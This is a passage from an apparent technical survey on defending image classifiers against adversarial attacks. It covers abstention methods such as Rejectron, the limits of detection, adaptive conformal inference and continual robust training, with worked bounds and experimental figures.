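The advantage under PGD becomes a clear disadvantage under the stronger attack. These standard attacks on the complete model did not exploit its most obvious weakness, which is that someone must supply the attack strength as an input. With that input set to 0, PGD at 8/255 reduced the model's accuracy to 11.68%. A defender can avoid this by always setting the input to 8/255, but accuracy on clean images then drops from 93.85% to 87.44%. Hou and Liu leave detecting an unknown attack strength to future work.

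### Smaller sets without a guarantee

The clearest benefit of robust training for conformal prediction is smaller prediction sets. Liu and colleagues consider adversarial training indispensable for this reason, and Qian and Xing also found that it shrinks the sets.

Higher robust accuracy does not always mean smaller sets. Liu and colleagues tested TRADES and MART, two refinements of adversarial training, and found that both raised accuracy under AutoAttack but often enlarged the sets. Bao and colleagues found that both methods shrank the sets on clean images from a reduced version of ImageNet, from an average of 56.63 labels after ordinary PGD training to 10.91 after TRADES and 11.30 after MART. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify why the results differ, but a defender evidently has to measure set size as well as robust accuracy.

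Robust accuracy gives only a weak lower bound on coverage. If the prediction set always includes the top label, coverage under an attack is at least the accuracy under that attack. For AMRM-Pure under ℓ1 attacks, this bound would be about 65%, well short of 90%, and it holds only for the attack tested.

Robust training can make coverage under new attacks less certain. When a defender applies PERCP to an ordinary model, the prediction sets may contain every label, so no attack can remove the true one. On a robust model, PERCP gives a lower threshold and smaller, useful sets. If a new attack defeats the training, those sets can miss the true label. The smaller sets are worth having, but their coverage under new attacks depends entirely on whether the robustness carries over.

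### What a bound on the gap would need

Dai and colleagues bound the average loss, whereas coverage depends on how many true labels cross the threshold. A bound on average loss implies a bound on coverage, but a weak one. Suppose the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the true label's probability and the threshold is 0.70. The true label drops out of the prediction set when its probability is below 0.30, which means a loss above 1.20. Since losses are never negative, the share of inputs with a loss above 1.20 is at most the average loss divided by 1.20. Guaranteeing 90% coverage this way requires an average loss of at most 0.12 under the unseen attack.

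Current models are far from this. Whenever the top label is wrong, the true label has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. A model with 62% robust accuracy therefore has an average loss of at least 0.26, even if it is perfectly confident on every image it gets right.

It is better to bound the rise in the conformal score directly. As the limits on distributions showed, a defender can guarantee coverage if the attack raises the true label's score by at most m, except on a share ρ of inputs. Variation can supply these two numbers. Let h be the model's raw outputs, and let the score be 1 minus the true label's probability. Moving the raw outputs by a distance d raises this score by at most about 0.354 · d, so

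share of inputs whose score rises by more than m ≤ 0.354 · V(h, T) / m

Guaranteeing the values in the earlier example, m = 0.05 and ρ = 0.03, would require V(h, T) to be at most 0.0042. The attack that removed "cat" from the prediction set moved the raw outputs by at least 1.3, and a variation this low would allow a change that large on only about one image in 300.

The defender would also need a proven upper limit on V(h, T). Variation regularisation estimates variation with a PGD search, which may miss the worst pair of pictures even within S. To get from S to T, the defender needs an expansion function with known constants that holds for the trained network. Massena and colleagues' Lipschitz networks come close to providing one for norm balls, since their design limits how fast the outputs can change at any radius. For a rotation or a patch, the defender would need a separate limit on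 how far the attack can move the outputs. Every expansion function is specific to a target T, so even a perfect version of this bound would require the defender to specify something about the attack in advance.

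## Allowing any input and refusing the doubtful ones

A defender who may decline to answer does not have to specify anything about the attack. The defence only has to identify the inputs on which its answer would be unreliable. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that this is possible for arbitrary test inputs, even if the attacker has unlimited computation and knows the model, the training data and the defence.

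One of their examples is a filter for explicit images. Spammers get past such filters with conspicuous changes far outside any small norm ball, such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture. The filter can either classify such a picture correctly or send it to a human moderator, but it must not pass it as harmless.

The guarantee limits wrong answers on test inputs and refusals on normal inputs. Without the second limit, a defender could avoid every error by refusing everything. The basic version has only two labels and assumes that the true label always follows a fixed rule f from a class C that the defender has chosen.

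### Why the defender also needs a batch of inputs

Being allowed to refuse inputs is not enough if the defender judges each one separately. Suppose a filter is right on 99.9% of normal pictures. An attacker needs to find only one explicit picture that the filter accepts as harmless, and can then send 10,000 copies with tiny variations. Almost every answer is then wrong, even though the filter's accuracy on normal pictures has not changed.

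Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the defender see a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to refuse. Ten thousand near-copies of one picture, for example, are suspicious as a group even if each one looks normal.

They illustrate this with a rule that labels a number positive if it lies in an unknown interval, and negative otherwise. If the training examples are negative at 2 and 9 and positive at 4 and 6, the interval must start between 2 and 4 and end between 6 and 9. The defender can refuse everything in those two regions and answer everywhere else without error, and doesn't need a batch to do so.

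The problem is harder if all the training examples are negative, as when a filter has never seen an illegal image. The interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. A defender without a batch must either refuse in every gap, and so refuse almost everything, or risk an attack concentrated in the gap that contains the interval. With a batch, the defender can choose a number k, refuse in every gap that contains more than k test inputs, and answer "negative" elsewhere. Since the interval fits inside a single gap, the defender makes at most k errors.

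With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and k = 100, the error rate is at most 1%. At most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 test inputs each. An average gap holds about 0.01% of normal inputs, so refusing inputs in 99 average gaps means refusing about 1% of normal inputs. An attacker who fills the widest gaps can raise that share to about 5.5%. A smaller k means fewer errors but more refusals.

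### How Rejectron chooses what to refuse

Rejectron, the main algorithm in the paper, extends this idea to other classes of rules. It takes n labelled training examples, n unlabelled test inputs and an error limit ε.

1. Find the classifier h in C that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. The attacker may see h before choosing the test inputs.

2. Search C for the classifier c with the highest value of

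 (share of the batch that is not yet refused and on which c and h disagree) − Λ · (share of training examples on which they disagree)

3. If this value is at most ε, stop, and answer with h on every input not yet refused.

4. Otherwise, refuse all inputs on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Because the weight Λ is n + 1, a single disagreement with h on the training examples subtracts (n + 1)/n from c's objective, which is more than c could gain on the batch. So c agrees with h on every training example but gives different answers on many test inputs. The training data give no reason to prefer either classifier on those inputs, so the defender refuses them.

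The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule f is in C and fits the training examples perfectly, so h agrees with f on all of them. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch without refusing, f would score above ε in step 2 and the algorithm could not stop. The argument holds wherever the test inputs came from. It also covers the repeated picture, because f disagrees with h on every copy.

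To limit refusals of normal inputs, Rejectron never refuses a training example. Each round refuses more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a small number of classifiers from C describes the whole refusal region. If C is simple enough, a region that has such a short description and contains none of the n training examples is unlikely to contain many new inputs from the same source.

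### The guarantee and its rate

The attacker in the theorem receives a batch of n normal inputs and may replace any number of them with anything. Let

ε* = √( 2d · log₂(2n) / n ) + log₂(1/δ) / n

If the defender runs Rejectron with ε = ε*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, it answers at most a share ε* of the altered batch wrongly, whatever the attacker did. The defender would also refuse at most a share ε* of the original batch, so the unaltered inputs it refuses make up at most that share.

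Here d is the VC dimension of C, the largest number of points that rules in C can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. For intervals d is 2, because an interval can label two points in all four ways but cannot label the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative. For linear classifiers d is one more than the number of values in each input.

With d = 10 and δ = 0.01, ε* is about 17% for 10,000 examples and about 2% for a million. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has d = 3,073, and getting ε* down to 5% would take about 66 million training images and a test batch of the same size.

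Apart from the logarithm, both rates shrink like √(d/n), so halving them takes about four times as much data. In ordinary learning, where test inputs come from the same source as training inputs, the error shrinks faster, like d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower decrease is unavoidable, because for every d there is a class on which any method's expected error and refusal rates add up to at least a constant times √(d/n). A similar bound applies to the size of the batch, so even with plenty of training data, a defender cannot get a strong guarantee for a small batch.

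The defender also has to recompute the refusal region for each new batch. The paper extends the guarantee to future inputs from the same distribution as the batch, but an attacker who has seen the region can look for an error outside it and repeat that error.

### The letter-recognition experiments

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. They built two test sets of 48,000 images each, and half the images in each set were normal. In the natural set, the other half were capital letters. In the adversarial set, the attacker took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels.

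The defence was a simplified, one-round version of URejectron that does not use training labels and works with more than two classes. The defender trained a second model to tell training images from test images, and refused the images this model most clearly classified as test images. With a suitable threshold, the defence made few errors on both test sets and refused few normal letters.

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to refuse doubtful inputs without seeing the test batch. Its error rate was 0.81% on the capital letters and 76.78% on the adversarial set. The second figure presumably covers only the altered letters, since half the set was normal. SelectiveNet refused 24% of the adversarial set and 21% of normal letters, so the attack barely raised its refusal rate.

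This confirms that a batch helps against repetition, but the attack was easy to spot because all 24,000 altered images came from eight originals. The neural network misclassified 1.3% of normal letters, so an attacker could have used about 300 different errors from the test letters. The one-round defence also lacks the theorem's guarantee, and nobody in these experiments designed an attack against the model that made the refusals.

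### Attacks that force refusals

There is no useful limit on how many attacked inputs the defender refuses, because refusing them is often correct. In the paper's bound, the share of the altered batch that the defender refuses is at most ε* plus the share that the attacker changed. For test inputs from another distribution, the total variation distance replaces the share changed. If ε* is 2% and the attacker alters 600,000 of a million inputs, the defender could refuse up to 620,000, of which at most 20,000 would be unaltered.

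Whether forced refusals matter depends on whose inputs the attacker alters. A spammer who triggers refusals mostly blocks spam. But if an attacker tampers with other people's medical scans, each refusal leaves a patient without a result, even though it prevents a wrong diagnosis, so the attacker has still stopped the service. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) accounts for this harm by counting a fixed loss for every abstention.

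A high refusal rate can also make the remaining answers less reliable than ε* suggests, because the guarantee limits errors as a share of the whole batch. If the attacker alters 900,000 of the million inputs, the guarantee still permits 20,000 wrong answers. The defender might answer only 80,000 unaltered inputs correctly and refuse the rest, which would make a fifth of all answers wrong.

### Rules that are simple enough to learn

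The guarantee replaces assumptions about the attack with assumptions about the labels. The true rule must be the same in training and at test time, so the guarantee does not cover a change in the law on what counts as an illegal image. The true rule must also belong to C. If the best rule in C is wrong on a share η of both training and test inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and refusals both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

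A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it leads to more refusals. Suppose C contains networks flexible enough to fit any labels on the training examples and the batch together. In its first round, Rejectron could find a network that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees on every test input that is not also a training example. Rejectron would then refuse nearly the whole batch, even without an attack. Deep networks are often this flexible, so the theorem gives them no useful guarantee, although a simplified method may still work in practice.

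Step 2 is also hard to compute. A defender can carry it out by building an artificial data set that contains each training example n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each unrefused test input once with the opposite label. The required c is the classifier in C that makes the fewest errors on this set. Often no classifier in C fits the set perfectly, and finding the best one is NP-hard even for very simple classes, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*.

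Klivans and colleagues also studied a model, introduced in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), in which the defender decides only whether to refuse the entire batch. They proved that this is no easier than refusing single inputs if the training inputs can have any distribution, because an efficient method for refusing batches can be turned into one for refusing single inputs. For linear classifiers, an efficient method of either kind would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. However, if the defender can ask for the labels of chosen inputs before the test batch arrives, they give an efficient method for linear classifiers that works for any training and test distributions.

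Other efficient methods assume the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first of these for linear classifiers and several other classes, and its procedure for removing outliers also works when an attacker chooses the test inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to richer classes. Its algorithm looks for a simple polynomial that takes much larger values on the test inputs than on the training inputs, refuses the inputs responsible, and repeats. For one class of quadratic rules, this reduced the running time from exponential in the number of input values to polynomial. Photographs do not follow any of these distributions, so the results do not yet apply to image classifiers.

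### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) adapts the problem to a stream of T inputs. In each round, the attacker either inserts any input it likes or lets a normal one through. The defender answers or abstains, then learns the true label. Wrong answers count against the defender in every round, but abstentions do so only on normal inputs.

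If the defender knows the distribution of normal inputs, the results are remarkably good. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a method with at most

d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

wrong answers, and on average at most two abstentions on normal inputs. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is at most 480 wrong answers, however many inputs the attacker inserts. The attacker may also react to everything that has happened so far.

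Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption, and the guarantees are weaker without it. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) kept both kinds of error to about T^(3/4), ignoring other factors, against an attacker who fixes all the insertions in advance. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT), which is about 3,200 for the same d and T before constants, and proved that no method can do better in general. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) corrected parts of the 2023 paper's argument for unknown distributions. It also allowed for random errors in the labels, but only for a simple threshold rule with a known distribution.

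A defence built in advance has to withstand attackers who adapt, but the theory for this is incomplete. When the distribution is unknown, Blanchard and colleagues cover adaptive attackers only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. Even there, the bound contains the fifth power of the number of input values, which for a CIFAR-10 image is about 3 × 10¹⁷, larger than the length of any real stream. Yu and Blanchard list general classes as an open question.

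### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

A more common approach is to add a detector that examines each input separately and refuses those that look attacked. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for norm balls, detecting attacked inputs is closely related to classifying them correctly, even though it seems easier. A model with a detector is robust on a picture at radius ε if it classifies the clean picture correctly and either refuses or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Anyone with such a model can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to refuse, that is robust at ε/2.

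1. Given a possibly attacked picture x̂, run the model with the detector. If it returns a label, use that label.

2. If it refuses, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that picture.

Suppose the attacker moved a clean cat photograph x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the model accepts it. Any picture the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The model correctly labels every picture it accepts within ε of x, so the answer is "cat".

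Conversely, a defender can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by refusing every input that has a differently classified picture within ε/2. Both constructions need a search that is infeasible for a large network. They are still useful for checking claims, because they need no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does.

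Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector on CIFAR-10 had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at a radius of 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that radius. The reported figures were so high mainly because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. For methods with proofs, the results closely matched the theory. The best certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

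The reduction requires a distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε, so it does not apply to patch attacks under the usual measure of a patch's size. It also covers only detectors with a fixed response to each picture, whereas Rejectron's response depends on the rest of the batch.

### A detector tested on unseen attacks

The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on attacks absent from its training. It compares two versions of each image. The first is the list of features that a neural network computes from the image. The defender makes the second by rounding each pixel value up or down to a neighbouring prime number, with secret bits determining the direction. Attacks tend to disturb the two versions differently, so the detector measures how much the image's neighbourhoods in the two versions differ. A small classifier uses six such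 measurements to decide whether the image has been attacked.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* trained this classifier on FGSM and PGD and tested it on the Carlini–Wagner attack, a query-based attack called Square, spatial changes and patches. It is encouraging that the last two fall outside the norm balls used in training, but none of the four was designed to evade the detector. Feature squeezing, a simple detector from 2018, was 89.5% to 94.5% accurate in the same test and did slightly better than the new method on Square. Yet feature squeezing is among the 12 detectors whose earlier results Tramèr found implausible, so good results on unseen standard attacks are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence.

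A separate experiment did include adaptive attacks. The attacker knew everything except the secret bits. It tried to cause a wrong label while keeping both versions of the image close to the originals, averaged over guesses of the bits. Detection fell to between 84% and 90% on three data sets. This attack is a reasonable start, but it minimised a substitute for the detector's measurements instead of directly attacking the detector's decision.

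The secret bits are also fixed for the whole deployment. An attacker might learn about them by sending many images and seeing which ones the detector refuses, or someone might leak them. The experiments covered neither case. Fresh random numbers for each input would avoid this problem.

Tramèr's check gives another reason for caution. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 96.6% of AutoAttack images, and its end-to-end accuracy, which also counts clean images accepted and classified correctly, was 94.1%. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, robust accuracy with detection was at least 88%. If that held against every attack within 8/255, it would imply that a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. In 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% at 4/255. Classifiers have improved since then, and secrecy may help, but a result this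 good should be tested with stronger attacks.

"Provable" in the title refers to a theorem that attacked images produce a larger mismatch than clean ones, by some margin. The theorem relies on assumptions about how the network responds to small changes, and the margin can be zero if clean images already vary too much. The theorem therefore does not rule out an attack that the detector misses.

### Refusing compared with a large conformal set

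A refusal gives the user the same information as a prediction set of all labels, so Rejectron can be turned into a set-valued method. The defender returns the single label h(x) when Rejectron answers and both labels when it refuses. The set misses the true label only when Rejectron answers wrongly, so it contains the true label for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs in any batch.

For 90% coverage, the defender sets ε = 0.1. The paper's more general bound then limits refusals on normal inputs to

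( 20d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ) / n

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 3.5%, so the sets for clean inputs average at most 1.035 labels. The guarantee is set before the attack, covers every change to the inputs, and holds against an attacker who knows the defence. It therefore meets all four requirements for an a-priori defence, but only for simple rules and large batches.

The batch makes such small sets possible. PERCP and the methods based on norm balls have to apply the same caution to every input, but Rejectron can limit its caution to regions where the batch contains many inputs on which equally good classifiers disagree.

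Conformal prediction has other advantages. It handles each input separately, works with any network and does not require the true rule to belong to a simple class. When there are many labels, it can also express partial doubt. Unlike a refusal, the set {cat, dog} still rules out other labels, such as lorry.

When a classifier refuses an input, someone or something else has to handle it. Yu and Blanchard suggest a cautious default, as in content moderation, or human review, as in medical diagnosis. Both must be able to cope with an attack. If a hospital's staff can review 500 scans a day, an attacker who causes 5,000 refusals creates ten days of work, even if the classifier never gives a wrong answer.

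## Learning from attacks as they occur

When a classifier sends doubtful pictures to human reviewers, the reviewers correctly label some attacked pictures. A defender can use these labels to improve the defence, which is the starting point of the fifth view. Its supporters accept that some new attacks will succeed, and they would judge a defence by how much damage each one does before the defence adapts.

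In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues argue that defences should learn from attacks as they occur. They point out that the usual definition of robustness describes a game that ends when an attack succeeds, after which the defender can only start again with another defence. But if spammers find a distortion that gets past a company's filter for explicit pictures, it matters a great deal whether the distortion works for a day or for a year. Software companies already accept a similar standard, since they promise to fix flaws quickly rather than to write programs without any. Relying on a fixed defence looks like a poor alternative, because no trained model has come close to withstanding all known types of attack at once.

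### What resilience requires

Dai and colleagues call this property adversarial resilience. In their definition, the attacker knows a set of perturbation regions that grows over time. If a new region joins the set at time t′, a resilient defence must meet four conditions.

1. Its error on the attacks known before t′ is at most δₖ.

2. Its error on all attacks, including the new one, is at most δᵤ. This limit may be higher than δₖ.

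3. Within a recovery time Δt, its error on all attacks, including the new one, is back to at most δₖ.

4. Its error on unaltered inputs never exceeds a separate limit.

For conformal prediction, an error would be a prediction set that omits the true label. With δₖ = 10%, δᵤ = 40% and Δt = 2 days, coverage would be at least 90% under old attacks and at least 60% under a new one, and would return to 90% within two days. The defender would also need a limit on set size.

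The second condition is the hardest to meet. The defender has to state the limit δᵤ before anyone has seen the attack it applies to, so the limit is itself an a-priori guarantee, though a weaker one. Setting δᵤ to 100% avoids this difficulty, but then a new attack may remove every true label until the recovery time is over.

Recovery is also difficult. The defender receives only the altered picture, without the original or the true label. The defender may have few examples of the new attack to train on, and training on them can make the model less resistant to older attacks. An attacker who knows that the defender learns from incoming pictures can also poison the training data with pictures that make the updated model worse.

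Dai and colleagues therefore propose an easier version, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender at some point learns exactly what changes the new attack can make. For example, researchers might publish the attack, or the company's security team might find it. The defender can then produce attacked examples from labelled training data, which removes the problems of missing labels and poisoning. But the recovery time now starts when the defender learns of the attack. If criminals keep an attack secret for a year, the defence can have an error of δᵤ for the whole year and still satisfy the definition.

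### Learning without knowing the perturbation region

A defender may be able to limit the number of successful attacks without describing what an attacker can do. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, proved such a limit for classifiers with two labels. The attacker sees the current classifier and alters each input within a region that the defender does not know. After each prediction, the defender learns the true label and may update the classifier. The theorem assumes that some rule in the defender's class C correctly classifies every permitted version of every input.

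The limit is the Littlestone dimension of C, which comes from the theory of learning one example at a time. It equals the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. The definition uses complete binary trees with an input at each branching point, where one branch is labeled "positive" and the other "negative". The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in C gives exactly the labels along that path.

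A method called the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which Nick Littlestone proposed in 1987, never makes more mistakes than this.

1. Keep all rules in C that agree with every label revealed so far.

2. For a new input, divide these rules into those that answer "positive" and those that answer "negative". Give the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension.

3. If the answer is wrong, discard the group that gave it.

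Suppose the remaining rules have dimension d. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new input would give a tree of depth d + 1. The group left after a mistake therefore has dimension at most d − 1, so there can be at most d mistakes.

An altered picture with its true label is another labelled example, and by assumption some rule in C labels all such examples correctly. Each successful attack therefore counts as an ordinary mistake, and the number of mistakes can never exceed the Littlestone dimension, whatever the region or the attacker's skill. The defender can state this limit before deployment. It applies to the total number of errors rather than the probability of an error on each input, and the defender never has to refuse an input, as Rejectron does.

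The limit depends heavily on C. For example, C might contain the rules that label a number positive if it is at most some boundary θ. If θ has 1,024 possible positions, the Littlestone dimension is log₂ 1,024 = 10, because each mistake can rule out half of the remaining positions. If θ can be any number between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite.

Without an attacker, the infinite class is easy to learn. After 1,000 labelled examples spread randomly between 0 and 1, the defender is unsure only about inputs between the highest positive example and the lowest negative one, which make up about 0.2% of new inputs. The class has a VC dimension of only 1, and this dimension largely determines how many random examples are needed to learn a class.

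Now suppose that every normal input is either 0, which is positive, or 1, which is negative. The attacker can raise a 0 to any point no higher than θ, and lower a 1 to any point above θ. In the first attack, the attacker moves a 1 to 0.5 if the classifier would call that point positive, and a 0 there if it would call it negative. The defender learns from the mistake which half of the interval contains θ, and the attacker repeats the attack at the midpoint of that half. For any number of attacks and any learning method without random choices, there is a value of θ at which every attack succeeds.

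More clean data would not help, since the defender already knows the distribution of normal inputs perfectly. Montasser and colleagues prove more generally that, with n possible boundaries, even a learner with this knowledge can suffer a number of successful attacks that grows like log n.

On a computer the Littlestone dimension is always finite, because a computer can represent only finitely many rules and the dimension is at most log₂ of their number. There are about 2⁶² standard 64-bit numbers between 0 and 1, so the boundary example allows at most about 62 successful attacks. This argument isn't useful for neural networks, because the limit for a network with 11 million 32-bit parameters could be as high as 352 million.

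The defender also needs labels quickly. If each label arrives 1,000 inputs late, an attacker can repeat a successful attack until the defender learns of it, so ten mistakes can become about 10,000.

A defender who wants to finish learning before deployment can instead query an attacker. Montasser and colleagues first consider a perfect attacker, which either finds a harmful change to a given example or confirms that none exists. The defender goes through the training set repeatedly, correcting the classifier after each successful attack, until no attack succeeds. This yields a robust classifier if the Littlestone dimension is finite and the training set is large enough. But someone has to program the perturbation region into the perfect attacker, and checking a whole region is usually infeasible.

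With an imperfect attacker such as PGD, the defender can keep a classifier once it has survived enough attacks in a row. If the defender can make at most ten mistakes, it has at most 11 classifiers to try. If one of them survives 137 attacks in a row on random examples, the defender can conclude with 99% confidence that this attacker succeeds against it at most 5% of the time (11 × 0.95¹³⁷ is just under 0.01). This conclusion applies only to the attacker the defender queried, and Montasser and colleagues note that a stronger attack might succeed much more often.

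### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

Conformal prediction has its own method for learning from mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, leave the model as it is and adjust how cautious the prediction sets are. In round t, the defender computes the threshold for an error level αₜ instead of the fixed target α. Once the true label is known, the defender sets

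αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which raises the threshold and makes the next set larger. A hit raises αₜ by 0.001 and makes the next set slightly smaller, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss. If αₜ falls below 0, the defender returns all labels, and if it rises above 1, the defender returns the empty set.

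The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that an attacker chooses, and its proof takes three steps.

1. Below 0, the set contains every label, so the next round is a hit and αₜ goes up. Above 1, the set is empty, so the next round is a miss and αₜ goes down. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

2. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ · (αT − number of misses), with t = T on the left-hand side.

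3. Since the left-hand side is limited, so is the difference between the number of misses and αT. Dividing by γT gives

| share of misses − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / ( γT )

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 91/T. The share of misses is within 9.1 percentage points of the 10% target after 1,000 rounds and within 0.91 points after 10,000.

The bound is tighter for having too many misses, the error that matters most, than for having too few. Because αₜ never falls below −0.01, the number of misses exceeds αT by at most (0.1 + 0.01)/0.01 = 11. There can be at most 111 misses in the first 1,000 rounds, so coverage is at least 88.9%. The allowance of 91 applies to having too few misses, which happens when the sets are bigger than they need to be.

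But the guarantee does not limit how the misses are spread over time. An attacker who controls the stream could first send 900 very easy inputs that still give hits as the sets shrink. This raises αₜ from 0.1 to 1. The next 112 sets can all miss, because it takes that many misses to bring αₜ below 0. Over all 1,012 rounds, the share of misses is 11.1%, which is within the bound.

The guarantee also does not require informative sets. Suppose an attack is so strong that only a set of all labels contains the true one. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the defender misses the true label 12 times in a row, then settles into about nine full sets followed by one miss. Coverage approaches 90%, but the defender does hardly better than a rule that ignores the input and returns all labels nine times out of ten.

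A large step size produces such sets even without an attack. With γ = 10 and a model whose ordinary sets always contain the true label, the defender repeatedly returns one ordinary set, one empty set and eight full sets. Yet the error bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.11 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for γ = 0.01, so a tight long-run bound does not show that the sets are useful. Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps make the level unstable, and they used γ = 0.005 in their experiments.

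Those experiments included daily forecasts of how much share prices would move. For four companies where a fixed error level clearly failed, the adaptive method kept coverage over two-year periods close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Markets suit the method because the correct answer is known by the next day and the forecaster's threshold does not affect prices. With photographs, the defender cannot update αₜ until somebody supplies the true label.

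Later work has tried to make the method react faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over short periods. Unlike a similar bound from 2021, it does not require the defender to know the size of the shift in advance. It still relies on the scores having a sufficiently smooth distribution, which an attacker has no reason to preserve. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past scores as new data arrive. This preserves the long-run guarantee, which depends only on the record of hits and misses and the update to αₜ, not on how the defender builds the sets.

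A defender could also give up the long-run guarantee. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), which studies how much extra error the guarantee causes, describes methods that detect a change in the data and then recalibrate. Their error rates are close to the best possible for methods of their type, but they lack the guarantee of long-run coverage on every sequence, which is the main reason to use the adaptive method against an attacker.

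### Retraining when a new attack appears

Changing the threshold cannot make a weak model more accurate. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) instead update the model in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. The defender trains the model against the attacks known at the start, then fine-tunes it (trains it briefly from its current state) each time a new attack becomes known.

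In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the defender first knew only ℓ2 attacks and then learned of spatial, ℓ∞ and recolouring attacks, in that order. Fine-tuning on only the newest attack caused severe forgetting. After the spatial update, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.45%. After the ℓ∞ update, accuracy under spatial attacks fell from 54.5% to 11.17%.

Two changes reduced this problem. The defender trained on a mixture of old and new attacks, choosing the more damaging ones more often. The defender also penalised the largest distance between the model's raw outputs for a clean picture and for an attacked version of it. Variation regularisation is similar but compares two attacked versions. A theorem supports the penalty by bounding the difference in loss between any two attacks in terms of the output distances they can cause. Unlike the 2022 bound, it does not require the new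 region to contain the old one. However, the defender still cannot compute the distance for an attack that does not exist yet.

The table shows percentage accuracy after each stage with both changes. "All four" means the attacker may use whichever of the four attacks is most harmful on each picture.

| Newly known attack | Clean | ℓ2 | Spatial | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | All four | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
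| ℓ2 (initial training) | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 31.27 | 17.17 |
| Spatial | 86.03 | 59.18 | 65.14 | 15.36 | 63.31 | 15.29 | 3.47 |
| ℓ∞ | 86.57 | 67.99 | 61.55 | 36.59 | 72.16 | 35.52 | 2.87 |
| Recolouring | 87.62 | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 | 3.35 |

Each update took about three hours and made the model much better, or at least no worse, against the newly known attack. But an update can also make the model more vulnerable to attacks the defender does not yet know about. The spatial update, for example, cut accuracy under the still unknown ℓ∞ attacks from 34.00% to 15.36%.

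These figures also show that current models are far from useful resilience. To satisfy the definition in this experiment, the defender would have to set δₖ to about 65% and δᵤ to about 85%.

Retraining from scratch on all four attacks took between 13 and 61 hours, depending on the method. The slowest method had the highest accuracy against all four attacks, at 37.44%. Fine-tuning on the worst known attack for each picture, without the penalty, ended at 36.02%, slightly better than the regularised fine-tuning in the table, but its last update took 8.45 hours. Regularised fine-tuning therefore recovered faster but was slightly less accurate. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-label part of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than fine-tuning, so it is unclear how general the CIFAR-10 results are.

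Recalibrating a conformal threshold, as PERCP does, is much quicker than fine-tuning. Running a 100-step attack on 4,500 calibration images takes 450,000 gradient computations, while ten rounds of fine-tuning on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with a 10-step attack on each, take about 5.5 million. If the fine-tuning takes three hours, recalibration should take about 15 minutes on the same hardware.

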